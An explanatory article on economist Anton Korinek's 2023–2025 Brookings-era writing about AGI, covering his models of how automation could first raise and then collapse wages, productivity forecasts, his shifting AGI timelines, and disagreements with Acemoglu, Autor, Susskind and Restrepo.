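# Anton Korinek's Brookings writing on AGI, wages and economic policy, 2023–2025

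## Who is Anton Korinek, and what did he argue at Brookings in 2023?

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies how artificial intelligence affects wages, growth and the distribution of income. From 2021 to 2025 he also held a series of fellowships at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington. Much of his work from those years concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines as the ability of AI systems to perform all tasks that humans can perform.

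Two other terms recur in his writing. The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital and other assets. Korinek put it at roughly two-thirds in *Anton Korinek* (Sablik, 2025), an interview for the Richmond Fed's magazine, while *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from 60 percent. Cognitive automation means machines taking over mental work, as earlier machines took over physical work.

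### Career, affiliations and interests

Korinek first specialized in financial crises. He wrote his 2007 Columbia dissertation on dollar borrowing in emerging markets, with Joseph Stiglitz as sponsor, and Brookings, on its page *Anton Korinek*, credits him with an influential framework for regulating capital flows into such economies. As a teenager in Austria, he had taught himself programming and studied neural networks. He turned to the economics of AI in 2015, when the technology was improving quickly and his first child had just been born. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he warned his future colleagues at Virginia about the change.

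Korinek was a Rubenstein Fellow at Brookings from 2021 to 2023, a nonresident fellow in 2023/24 and a visiting fellow in 2024/25, according to his June 2025 CV (Korinek, 2025). Brookings now lists him as a former nonresident senior fellow.

He also has ties to the AI industry. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, named him one of ten members of its new Economic Advisory Council. He takes no pay for the seat, to keep his independence as a researcher (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). In 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining the company, on leave from Virginia, as a founding hire of its Anthropic Institute. He would lead research on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. (Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it meets the definition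 of AGI.) He earlier received grants from Longview Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism's Long-Term Future Fund, both of which support work on the risks of advanced AI. His 2023 texts predate the council seat by two years, but his later ones deserve a little more caution because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the belief that AI will soon be very powerful.

Brookings published only some of Korinek's work from the fellowship years. This included the working paper by Korinek and Juelfs (2022), *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, the panel transcript that Korinek edited as *Exploring the impact of language models on cognitive automation*, and the article by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), *Machines of mind*. His formal model of the road to AGI is in a paper with Donghyun Suh. Two networks of academic economists, the National Bureau of Economic Research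 and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, issued it as a working paper, and Korinek and Suh posted it on a public preprint server. The paper mentions Brookings only as one of their affiliations. The International Monetary Fund's magazine published Korinek's December 2023 essay on planning for AGI.

### Why scarce labor has supported wages

Since the Industrial Revolution, wages have on average grown about as fast as output. Korinek's worry about AGI starts from the reason for this. Production has always needed people as well as machines. Machines can keep being added, but the number of workers grows slowly, so investment and invention leave more equipment per worker and make another hour of work worth more. Employers competing for workers then bid up wages. In webinar slides presenting *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2023) wrote that labor has been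 "the bottleneck in production".

Economists call technological progress neutral when workers and owners of capital gain from it in proportion, so that the labor share stays constant. No economic law requires progress to be neutral. Korinek and Megan Juelfs, of the University of Virginia's business school, note that the labor share has already fallen in most countries in recent decades, and that real wages for less-educated Americans have stagnated or declined. They ask what would happen if this trend continued to its limit.

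Korinek and Juelfs distinguish between two questions that people often confuse: whether technology can lower the demand for labor outright, so that pay falls while output rises, and whether machines could replace every kind of work. Write F(ℓ, m) for the output that an economy gets from labor ℓ and machines m. Labor is perfectly substitutable if, for any ℓ and m, some additional quantity of machines Δm makes F(0, m + Δm) at least as large as F(ℓ, m). This means that enough machines could produce the same output without any human work. People might still keep their jobs if the machines cost too much, so Korinek and Juelfs call labor economically redundant only when machines can do any valuable task for less than it costs to keep a human worker alive.

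The cost of a machine that can do a job caps the wage for that job. When that cap fell in the past, workers moved to work that only humans could do. If no such work remains, the cap falls for all workers, and Korinek and Juelfs calculate how long it would take for labor to become redundant. Suppose it costs c_m to replace a unit of labor in its most expensive use, subsistence costs c_0, and machine costs halve every two years. Machines then become as cheap as subsistence, making labor redundant, after 2 × log₂(c_m/c_0) years. For a starting cost of $1 billion and subsistence of $1,000, that is about 40 years, or about 80 if costs take four years to halve.

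Wages can also fall below subsistence while production still requires human labor. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy where somebody has to switch on the machines every morning. Production stops without that person, but a second worker adds almost nothing, so the market wage collapses when millions of people compete for such work. Wages are protected when there is enough work that machines cannot do, relative to the number of people who want it.

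They then go through the standard objections. The "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, does not apply to their argument, because they claim only that jobs might not pay a living wage, not that jobs would run out. Comparative advantage, the principle that a country gains from trade even if its partner is better at making everything, does not refute the argument either, because trade theory takes a country's workers as given and does not address whether their output covers the cost of feeding them.

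The history of new jobs is harder to dismiss. They cite a finding that 63.5% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940, and reply only that 250 years of experience do not make a law. That is fair, but their argument then depends on the premise that the brain is a computing device which hardware and software can eventually match. They also allow for "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, which people may want to reserve for humans. Enough of these jobs could hold wages up if customers can tell human work from machine work, still care about the difference, and have the income to pay.

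If wages collapse, people will need another source of income. Korinek and Juelfs recommend letting people stop working gradually, starting with those whose jobs are least productive and least satisfying. They prefer an unconditional basic income to benefits that require work, but they do not want it to replace the existing welfare system immediately, since that would hurt the neediest.

### The panel with David Autor, ChatGPT and Claude

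In August 2022, Korinek and Juelfs wrote that AI was "clearly nowhere near" doing all human work. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. Early in 2023 (his CV lists it under February), Korinek organized and moderated a panel on cognitive automation with one human guest, the MIT labor economist David Autor, and two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. He gave each model his questions, Autor's transcribed answers and the other model's output. His prompt instructed ChatGPT to play down concerns about cognitive automation, and Claude to argue that automation could in the long run free humanity from the need to work.

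Autor declined to make a forecast. He explained that earlier computers could only follow rules a programmer had written, so they could not do work that people do without being able to explain how. Economists could therefore say which jobs were safe. Language models learn from examples instead, and Autor could no longer say with confidence what they would be unable to do. He still thought society had a choice. He wanted public research money to go into AI that, like a cookbook for someone who can already cook, would raise the value of expertise that nurses, repairers or managers already have.

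ChatGPT's answers repeatedly stated that wages and productivity rise if firms use AI to complement workers, and that displacement and inequality follow if firms use it to replace them. Korinek was a little disappointed that ChatGPT did not stick to its role, as Claude did. Claude's text granted that AI might displace many existing jobs, presented the result as material abundance and freedom from drudgery, and proposed a basic income and taxes on the returns from AI to spread the gains.

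Korinek assigned the two models their roles in the prompts, so their disagreement is not evidence about which outcome is more likely. The transcript is more interesting as a test of what the models could do. Brookings left their answers unedited, including one in which Claude attributed an argument to "OpenAI's Dario Amodei", who is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that built Claude. Korinek judged that Autor's insights were clearly the most novel, though he would not have been surprised to see a model outperform all humans at such predictions within years.

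On March 15, 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Korinek explained what was new about cognitive automation at the Brookings webinar *ChatGPT and the Future of Work*. He said it affects a different group of workers than factory machinery did, and spreads much faster because a hundred million people can use copies of the same software within weeks. It also erodes what he called "our last comparative advantage versus machines". He thought people doing many cognitive tasks might become "rubber stampers with a human veneer" over the next five or ten years.

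### "Machines of Mind": the productivity case

Two months later, Korinek co-wrote a much more optimistic piece with Martin Baily of Brookings and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. They argued that language models would bring a boom in productivity (the output an economy gets from an hour of work) through two channels.

The simpler one is that people get more done. Under Hulten's theorem, a productivity gain in one part of a competitive economy raises total output by the size of the gain times that part's share of the economy. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive over a decade or two, and cognitive work accounts for 60% of value added, output rises by 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. The 30% figure is illustrative and generous. The paper's main evidence from a real workplace was a study of call-center staff, who became 14% more productive with an AI assistant. At 14%, the same formula gives an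 8.4% rise in output, close to Goldman Sachs's global estimate of 7%, which Baily and colleagues call reasonable.

Cognitive workers also invent things and put inventions to use, which is why the authors considered faster innovation the more important channel. If productivity was growing by 2% a year and the people behind that growth became 20% more productive, the rate would rise by a fifth, to 2.4%. They write that this would leave the economy 5% larger after ten years. Compounding makes it only 4% larger than the slower-growing economy, since 1.024¹⁰ is 1.268 and 1.02¹⁰ is 1.219. The 5% may come from measuring the gap against output in the starting year, which gives 4.9%.

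A bigger liberty sits in their twenty-year projection. There the growth rate rises by a full percentage point, from a baseline of 1.5% to 2.5%. By the rule in their own example, that would take a 67% gain in the productivity of innovators, not 20%. The choice matters a good deal to the result:

| Assumption | Productivity after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Baseline growth of 1.5% a year | +35% (the authors give 33%) |
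| Baseline plus the one-time 18% gain | +59% |
| The same, with growth one point faster (the authors' projection) | +93% |
| The same, with growth only a fifth faster, at 1.8% | +69% |

The near doubling of output that they describe thus depends on an acceleration for which they give no separate evidence. They openly acknowledged the uncertainty and the delays, since firms have to reorganize and retrain before they benefit from a new technology, although AI that arrives through existing office software might spread faster than electricity did. They also expected official statistics to miss part of the gain, because statisticians sometimes assume that the value of cognitive output is proportional to the labor that went into it. That is true, but it makes the forecast hard to test. In September 2026 Korinek told Cole that AI was still not visible in the macroeconomic data.

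Baily and colleagues expected severe disruption to jobs but full employment in the long run. They reasoned that most working-age adults want or need to work whatever the pay, so people who lose one job look for another, and wages adjust until employers hire them. They therefore expected automation to affect "wages and income" more than the number of jobs. Wages could rise or fall, depending on whether AI takes over small parts of a job, leaving the worker indispensable, or most of it. This time the losers could include highly paid professionals, whose costly training might become obsolete. The transition could still be difficult. In the most extreme scenario of the 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues, where displaced workers have to search for work in other occupations, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030.

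Near its end, the article turns to AGI and becomes less optimistic. It argues that the scarcity of labor has held back growth but also spread its benefits, because wages are the market value of scarce labor. If machines can replace labor across a wide range of tasks, growth may take off while the value of labor declines. This is compatible with the argument about employment, because a labor market that clears through wages can keep everyone in work at almost any level of pay, including pay too low to live on, as Korinek and Juelfs had warned the year before. The article doesn't explain how far automation can go before wages start to fall, a question Korinek took up with Suh.

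## When would wages rise, and when would they collapse, on the way to AGI?

In March 2024 Korinek and Suh published a model in which automation first raises wages and may later lower them. Whether wages fall depends on how quickly machines take over the work that people can do and how quickly the economy builds more machines.

### How automation can raise wages and then lower them

The model divides every job into atomistic tasks, small units of work that never change. Tasks differ in complexity, meaning how hard they are to automate, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to do them. At any given time, machines can do every task up to a certain complexity, called the automation index. This limit rises exponentially, as computing power has. Only people can do more complex tasks, but on tasks that machines can do, a unit of capital does the same work as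 a unit of labor.

The tasks also complement each other. A restaurant that doubles its cooks without adding waiters will not serve twice as many meals. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below one in their model, so doing too little of one task limits how much the others add to output.

Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of capital, L the amount of labor and A the level of productivity. As long as labor is scarce, firms give machines every task they can do and keep people for the others. Output is then

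Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5, the value in the paper's main simulations, this shortens to Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L].

Labor is scarce while K/L is greater than Φ/(1−Φ), meaning that each automated task has more capital than each human task has labor. Once K/L falls below that threshold, there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do, so some workers return to tasks that machines also do. There, an extra worker is worth as much as an extra unit of capital, and output becomes A × (K + L). The wage and the return on capital both equal A, so a wage collapse in this model is a fall to A rather than to zero.

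The threshold does not depend on σ. Workers can be essential as a group and still earn little because there are too many of them, like the people competing to switch on the machines in Korinek and Juelfs's example.

The paper's simplest case has one unit of capital, one unit of labor and σ = 0.5. The formulas then give these values, in multiples of A:

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
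|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 29% | 1.71 | 1.46 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 50% or more | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the start, the capital stands idle. Using it for a few tasks frees workers to do more of the others, and output rises enough to make an hour of human work more valuable. Economists call this the productivity effect. The displacement effect works against it, because workers who lose a task move into the remaining ones, where each extra hour adds less. As automation continues, the productivity effect weakens because capital has to cover more tasks, while displaced workers have fewer tasks to move into. In this example, the displacement effect becomes the stronger of the two once machines do 29% of the tasks, and wages start to fall. At 50%, wages are back at their original level, although the economy produces twice as much.

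The fall can also be much more abrupt. With ten units of capital per unit of labor and σ = 0.2, the wage climbs to nearly seven times A, then drops by about 85% as automation goes from roughly 83% to 91% of tasks. Wage growth keeps accelerating until shortly before the drop.

### The race between automation and investment

These examples hold capital fixed. In reality, automation raises the return on capital, which encourages investment, and more capital per worker raises wages. It also raises the share of tasks that machines must be able to do before labor loses its scarcity, from 50% when there are equal amounts of capital and labor to 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labor. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

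To find the long-run outcome, they assume that task complexity has no upper limit, that the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant yearly rate, and that the saving rate stays at its long-run level. Capital can then grow by at most (A − ρ − δ)/η a year, where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η measures how strongly people dislike uneven consumption over time. They set A = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1 and η = 2, so the maximum is 18% a year.

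Faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9% a year, because wages grow at twice the automation rate, reaching 18% growth at that limit. Beyond 9%, investment cannot keep up, and wage growth falls to 12% when automation runs at 12%, to 6% at 15%, and to zero at 18%. Above 18%, wages collapse to A, even though some work always remains that only people can do.

The March 2024 text gives 1 as the limit of the labor share between the 9% and 18% thresholds, which is inconsistent with its own growth rates. In that range, output grows by 18% a year, wages grow more slowly and the number of workers is constant, so the labor share must tend to 0. Workers could still get steadily richer as their share falls.

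The yearly automation rate depends on how fast the automation index grows and how thick the tail of very complex tasks is. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, estimated that the effective compute behind leading AI systems (computing power for training, adjusted for better algorithms) was growing about tenfold a year. If the automation index grew that fast, a 1% automation rate would mean that ten times as much compute lets machines take over only 1% of the remaining human tasks. Wages would avoid collapse as long as each tenfold increase automated less than about a sixth of those tasks. One percent seems low given how much more AI systems can do than in 2022, though statistical offices do not count atomistic tasks.

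For wages to rise, investment also has to go into equipment that people use. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) describes an economy with one sector that runs on robots alone and another that combines workers with equipment. When robots become more efficient, investors move capital out of the workers' sector, and wages can fall even as total output rises. Wages grow only if productivity in the workers' sector improves fast enough to compensate. If equipment earns a third of that sector's income, productivity there has to grow more than half as fast as the efficiency of robots.

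### Four simulations

All four simulations start with machines doing about 61% of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor. Korinek and Suh chose these values to produce a labor share of 66%. The starting wage is then about 1.40. In a collapse, it falls about 64%, to 0.5, while the return on capital roughly triples. The two dates for AGI come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in 2023 expected it in 5 to 20 years.

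| Scenario | Work that only people can do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrinks by 1% a year and never runs out | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep up |
| AGI in 20 years | Runs out after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before AGI arrives; growth reaches 18% |
| AGI in 5 years | Runs out after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth reaches 18% sooner |
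| Bout of automation | Shrinks very fast at first, but a part never runs out | Wages collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

Wages collapse before AGI arrives because labor stops being scarce while some tasks still require humans. With the starting amount of capital, this happens when machines can do 82% of tasks. In the five-year scenario, machines take over about 8% of all tasks each year, so they would reach 82% in just under three years, and investment is too slow to raise that threshold much. The twenty-year scenario allows more time to invest, which delays the collapse but can't prevent it, because no finite amount of capital keeps labor scarce once machines can do every task.

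After the collapse, wages stay at 0.5 while output grows 18% a year, doubling about every four years. Wages stay flat because A is constant; if AI also automates research and A rises, wages rise too. The growth rate also depends on A, and by the same formula, A = 0.3 would give long-run growth of 8%. For comparison, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues published in 2026 and benchmarked against this model, among others. Four years of growth at 18% would nearly double GDP.

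The bout of automation is the most interesting case for policy because the damage is temporary. Korinek gives the automation of cognitive labor as one possible trigger. Wages recover once enough new capital accumulates to make the remaining human work scarce again, but people who live on their wages have to get by on lower pay for years before that happens.

It is unclear whether more automation would raise or lower wages in today's economy. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) derives the wage-maximizing labor share from the ratio of capital to labor and estimates that more automation would still raise average wages, though possibly not in every sector. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply the opposite. With 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor, their formula has wages peaking when about 58% of tasks are automated, and their simulations begin slightly past that, at 61%. So even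 in their business-as-usual scenario, wages rise only because people keep investing. These values are weak evidence against the 2026 estimate, because Korinek and Suh chose them to match the labor share, not to locate the peak.

The simulations also let capital move freely between tasks, which AI chips and data centers can't do. In an extension, Korinek and Suh consider a sudden advance that makes many tasks automatable before anyone has built the compute for them. Workers keep doing these tasks at first. Wages then fall gradually as compute replaces these workers, and rise again once the last of them has moved to other work.

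Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also finds that the transition is gentler when compute is the bottleneck. In his model, some groups' wages then fall for a while, but total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, wages can drop suddenly.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, also proves that total wages after AGI never fall below those of an economy that has no compute at all, because people could always set up a zone without AGI and live as before. This result is compatible with a wage collapse in the Korinek–Suh model, where workers earn A both without any automation and after a collapse. In the simulations, A is 0.5, but wages start at 1.40 because workers have machines to work with. Wages can therefore fall from 1.40 to 0.5 without going below Restrepo's minimum. Restrepo adds that the proof fails if people in the zone need other scarce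 resources, such as land, for which they would have to compete with the AGI economy.

### Do human tasks have a maximum complexity?

Wages eventually collapse in the two AGI scenarios because Korinek and Suh assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity. Like Korinek and Juelfs, they treat the brain as a computing device, a premise Korinek repeated in slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024). Since the brain's computing power is finite, this premise implies that a finite amount of computation is enough for anything a person can do. An index that grows exponentially will eventually reach that amount.

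So far, however, people have kept finding new kinds of work, and Korinek and Juelfs replied only that the past pattern need not continue. The economist Noah Smith suggests in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that these new tasks may also explain why pay has risen. The median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer, judging it and perhaps trying again, all of which people did long before language models existed. A machine that can do each atomistic task can therefore do a new job as soon as that job exists.

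This reply shows that new job titles alone don't protect workers, but it assumes that combining small tasks is no harder than doing them one at a time. Running a project for a year takes more than a long series of well-spent hours, so complexity may grow as more tasks are combined, and the limit on how complex human work can get may be higher than a list of basic mental functions suggests. There is still a limit, though, because the person running the project has a finite brain.

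The claim that human work will never run out is easier to defend if it rests on people's preference for having humans do certain jobs, such as the "nostalgic jobs" of Korinek and Juelfs. In 2024 Korinek added human athletes, artists, and people who judge whether AI systems act on human values. He expects even these jobs to decline over time, and regards other obstacles to automation, such as slow adoption and unwritten know-how, as temporary.

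High wages are a reason to automate. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines that can do all work are possible at some finite cost, however high, continued wage growth will eventually make them worth building and so end business as usual, even without a sudden advance in AI. The blogger lydianottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, hoped that people could use AI to extend their abilities and keep adding tasks at the top of the range, but found the incentive to automate "pretty sobering".

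Korinek adds the example of horses to his earlier reply about comparative advantage. Horses still have a comparative advantage in something, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. He and Trammell partly answer this example by noting that total real spending on horses has since risen and fallen without approaching zero. They conclude that economic theory cannot predict what people will pay for old-fashioned human services.

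### Scarce resources and unequal skills

In the business-as-usual scenario, wages do worse if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor is no longer scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain that only humans can do. Each new machine has less of the resource to work with, so the return on capital falls until investment no longer keeps up with automation.

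The 10% is probably too high. Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources below 5% and see no appreciable rise. A smaller share would delay the decline in wages without ruling it out. The extension also keeps A constant, whereas in Trammell and Korinek's version technology keeps improving and output grows despite the fixed supply of land. Still, scarcity could also hurt workers as consumers. Korinek thinks the prices of computers, robots and labor may fall relative to those of housing, energy and food, in which case a given wage would buy less of what people need most.

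In the basic model, all workers are identical. In another extension, Korinek and Suh give each worker a skill level, defined as the most complex task they can perform. When the automation index passes that level, the worker's pay drops to A. Workers above it benefit because they have more machines to work with and fewer competitors. If skills have no upper limit, a shrinking elite earns ever more while almost everyone else ends up earning A. Tasks are ranked by the computation they require, so the workers at the bottom need not be those with the least schooling. Korinek cites early studies which found that language models help less experienced workers most, and he takes this as the beginning of a devaluation of professional skills.

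A job can survive even when machines can do most of its tasks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats a job as a bundle of core tasks that disappears only when machines can do all of them. If machines can do 90% of tasks, and the tasks in a job are a random selection, a job with five core tasks has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being fully automated, so about two in five such jobs still need a person. These jobs also disappear as automation approaches 100%, but pay in the last of them may keep rising even as the average wage across the whole workforce goes to zero.

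## How did his expectations change between 2023 and 2025, and who disagreed?

Korinek and Suh took the dates in their simulations from Hinton. Korinek's own expectations are harder to establish, because he mostly wrote about what could happen and rarely said what he expected.

### His dates for AGI

In October 2018, Korinek told Newman (2018), in *What if humans are no longer earth's most intelligent beings?*, that AI would be better than people at nearly everything by the second half of the century, and that general AI might arrive in 15 to 50 years. He argued that AI was improving exponentially while human intelligence stayed roughly constant. He later told Sablik that a chatbot demonstration in September 2022 had left him "quite blown away" and made him realize that powerful general-purpose systems would come much sooner than he had expected.

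Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (December 2023) described three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five. He gave each a probability above 10%. This implies only that AGI has a more than 20% chance of arriving within 20 years and that business as usual has a more than 10% chance of continuing, which leaves almost 70 percentage points unassigned. He called the 20-year scenario his baseline and the five-year scenario aggressive, and he presented the curves for wages and output as possibilities rather than forecasts.

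Korinek took fast progress seriously because the compute used to train leading systems had doubled every six months for a decade and the largest models were, by many measures, already close to the human brain in complexity. He kept the slower scenarios because leading experts disagreed widely.

Korinek repeated the three scenarios in his October 2024 slides for the Joint Vienna Institute and in an April 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which UVA Darden, his business school, wrote up. The time to AGI got shorter on each occasion:

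| Date | What he said about AGI | Years this implies | How firmly he said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | In 15 to 50 years | 2033–2068 | He believed it "may" happen then |
| December 2023 | In 5 years, in 20 years, or business as usual | 2028 or 2043 | Each above 10% |
| October 2024 | Within 3–5 years, within 20, or business as usual | 2027–2029, or by 2044 | Each above 10% |
| April 2025 | In 2–5 years, in 10–20, or business as usual | 2027–2030, or 2035–2045 | The fast scenario is closest to the AI labs' predictions |
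| September 2025 | Perhaps "within a couple of years" | About 2027 | Only as an "if" |

The date of Korinek's fast scenario hardly changed after 2023, but he came to think the scenario more likely. In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (December 2024), he wrote that the world was increasingly likely to change fundamentally before his children had grown up; the older one turns 18 around 2033. A month later, in UVA Darden's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?*, he still attributed the shortest timelines, of a year or two, to "some experts".

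In September 2025, Korinek gave his own view, telling Sablik that his "personal best guess" was that the leading labs were "not too wrong" about their timelines, though it might take a little longer. The forecasts he had cited the year before included one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who expected transformative AI by 2027. Sablik had asked about transformative AI, so even Korinek's answer is not quite a prediction of AGI.

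The main new reason he gave was the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. At the San Francisco Fed he described asking OpenAI's o1 to log-linearize an equation, a laborious way of approximating it with a simpler one. The model took 53 seconds, while a co-author who didn't trust the answer needed about two and a half hours to get the same result by hand.

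Korinek said that "in some sense" AGI had already arrived, "subject to context window limits", meaning limits on how much text a model can process at once. This is a much looser sense of AGI than he and Suh use, and in the same talk he put AGI between two and 20 years away. His examples also come from formal work with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about nursing or plumbing. By September 2025 he thought people were underestimating robotics too.

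He never dropped business as usual from his list, and he went on recommending that governments plan for several futures at once.

### What happens when AI does the research

Korinek and Suh extend their 2024 model by letting machines do research as well, which raises productivity, A. Here Γ is the fraction of research tasks that machines can do, and θ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If each discovery makes the next one harder, θ is negative.

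An extra 1% of capital then raises knowledge by Γ/(1−θ)% in the long run. An extra 1% of knowledge raises output, and saving part of that output eventually raises capital by 1/(1−Φ)%, where Φ is again the fraction of production tasks that machines can do. If the product of the two effects is greater than one, each round of this loop is larger than the last and growth accelerates without limit:

Γ / [(1−Φ) × (1−θ)] > 1

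Growth explodes once machines can do just over half of the tasks in both research and production if θ = 0, or just over three quarters if θ = −2. Output then becomes infinite within a finite time, which economists call a singularity. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this happens shortly after year 10.

In the extension, pay takes off along with A even after a wage collapse, while the labor share keeps falling. However, Korinek and Suh prove this only for σ = 1, where a shortage of human work holds back output less than in their main simulations. They also expect scarce resources to eventually slow both production and research.

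Korinek returned to the question with Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Their model has two feedback loops, in which progress in one field of research speeds up others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. In September 2026 Korinek told Cole that fully automating AI research might bring a growth explosion "within as little as three years". Both figures depend on full automation, and neither is an estimate of when that will happen.

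Trammell and Korinek are more cautious in their review. They conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself, whereas automating production would raise growth dramatically. Davidson and colleagues' result also requires some automation outside software, and if there are bottlenecks, it holds only if machines take over tasks fast enough.

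Restrepo also assumes that AI can do science, but growth does not explode in his model because compute grows at a constant rate g. Output then grows at g × (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 2, output grows steadily at 1.5 times the rate of compute. Growth could explode only if compute grew ever faster, so the dispute is partly about how quickly a richer economy can build chips, data centers and power plants.

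By 2026 leading AI researchers were working on the question with him. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki are among his co-authors on Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

### Economists who disagreed

On April 25, 2024, Korinek moderated the Brookings webinar *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. His guests included Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whose models of automation he and Suh had built on, and Daniel Susskind of King's College London, who wrote *A World Without Work*.

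Acemoglu argued that AI's effect on jobs depends on what people choose to build. Firms can use it to automate tasks, but also to give workers better information or to create new products and new work, which he considered the internet's greatest benefit. He thought the pursuit of AGI and large firms' wish to cut labor costs were pushing investment toward automation, and he wanted society to abandon its "obsession" with both.

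Acemoglu also expected change to be slow. When Korinek estimated that AI tools made him at least 15 or 20% more productive, Acemoglu suggested 5%. He foresaw no massive effects on the labor market within two years, and the aggregate data so far support him. He was less far-sighted about science. He saw "zero probability" that AI at its level then could make a breakthrough, but AI has since moved well beyond that level and made several. He also pointed out that the United States had five times as many patents as in 1980, yet productivity was growing as slowly as at any time in the 20th century. This is a better objection to explosive growth driven by research, because it suggests that more discoveries need not make an economy more productive.

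Susskind liked the idea of steering technology but doubted that people could do it reliably. For example, a diagnostic system designed to help doctors might become so good that the doctor gets in the way. Acemoglu replied that some cases are clear enough. Software that shows teachers where a pupil is struggling helps them, he said, but almost all the money was going into automated teaching, which does not.

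Susskind was closer to Korinek on the long run. He thought there was enough work for the time being, though some of it was out of reach for people who lacked the skills, lived in the wrong place or couldn't see themselves in the available jobs. Later in the century, he thought, there might be too little demand for human work of any kind. Korinek ended the webinar by saying he dreamed of a future in which his children and grandchildren would not have to work as hard, as long as everyone shared in the gains. Korinek and Acemoglu thus disagreed about both the goal and how fast AI would advance.

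In January 2025 Korinek told UVA Darden that economists had spent decades refuting the lump-of-labor fallacy, so they might fail to notice when the rules changed. He may be right about the profession, but this doesn't answer Acemoglu, who does expect automation to hurt workers.

Restrepo, who like Korinek joined Anthropic's advisory council in 2025, assumes AGI will arrive and is less pessimistic about wages. His chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, *We Won't be Missed: Work and Growth in the AGI World*, distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. An economy can't keep growing without doing more bottleneck work, so machines eventually take on all of it. From then on, a worker's labor is worth at most as much as the compute needed to replace it. Wages stay above zero because compute remains scarce,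 but labor's share of income falls toward zero because compute keeps growing and the number of workers does not. People may keep many supplementary jobs, but without steadily rising pay, because high wages would make those jobs worth automating.

How soon this matters depends on the amount of compute. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers together currently match between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains. The labor share would approach zero only if compute expanded enormously or AI needed far less of it than a brain does.

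David Autor, Korinek's guest on the 2023 panel, has put more weight on new kinds of work and on the expertise jobs require. Korinek and colleagues draw on both ideas in their 2026 paper. They cite Autor's work with Neil Thompson, in which the effect on wages depends on which tasks a machine takes over. Pay rises if the machine does the simple parts of a job, because the remaining work requires more expertise, and falls if it does the expert parts, because more people can do what is left.

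Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but made up for only about half of it from 1987 to 2017. Korinek and Suh had argued that new jobs merely recombine old tasks. Their argument applies once machines can do all of those tasks, so Autor could still be right about the years before then.

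### The scenarios of September 2026

In the 2026 paper, Korinek, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones and their colleagues compare three possible paths to 2030 without assigning probabilities to them. In these paths, AI takes over only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
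| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
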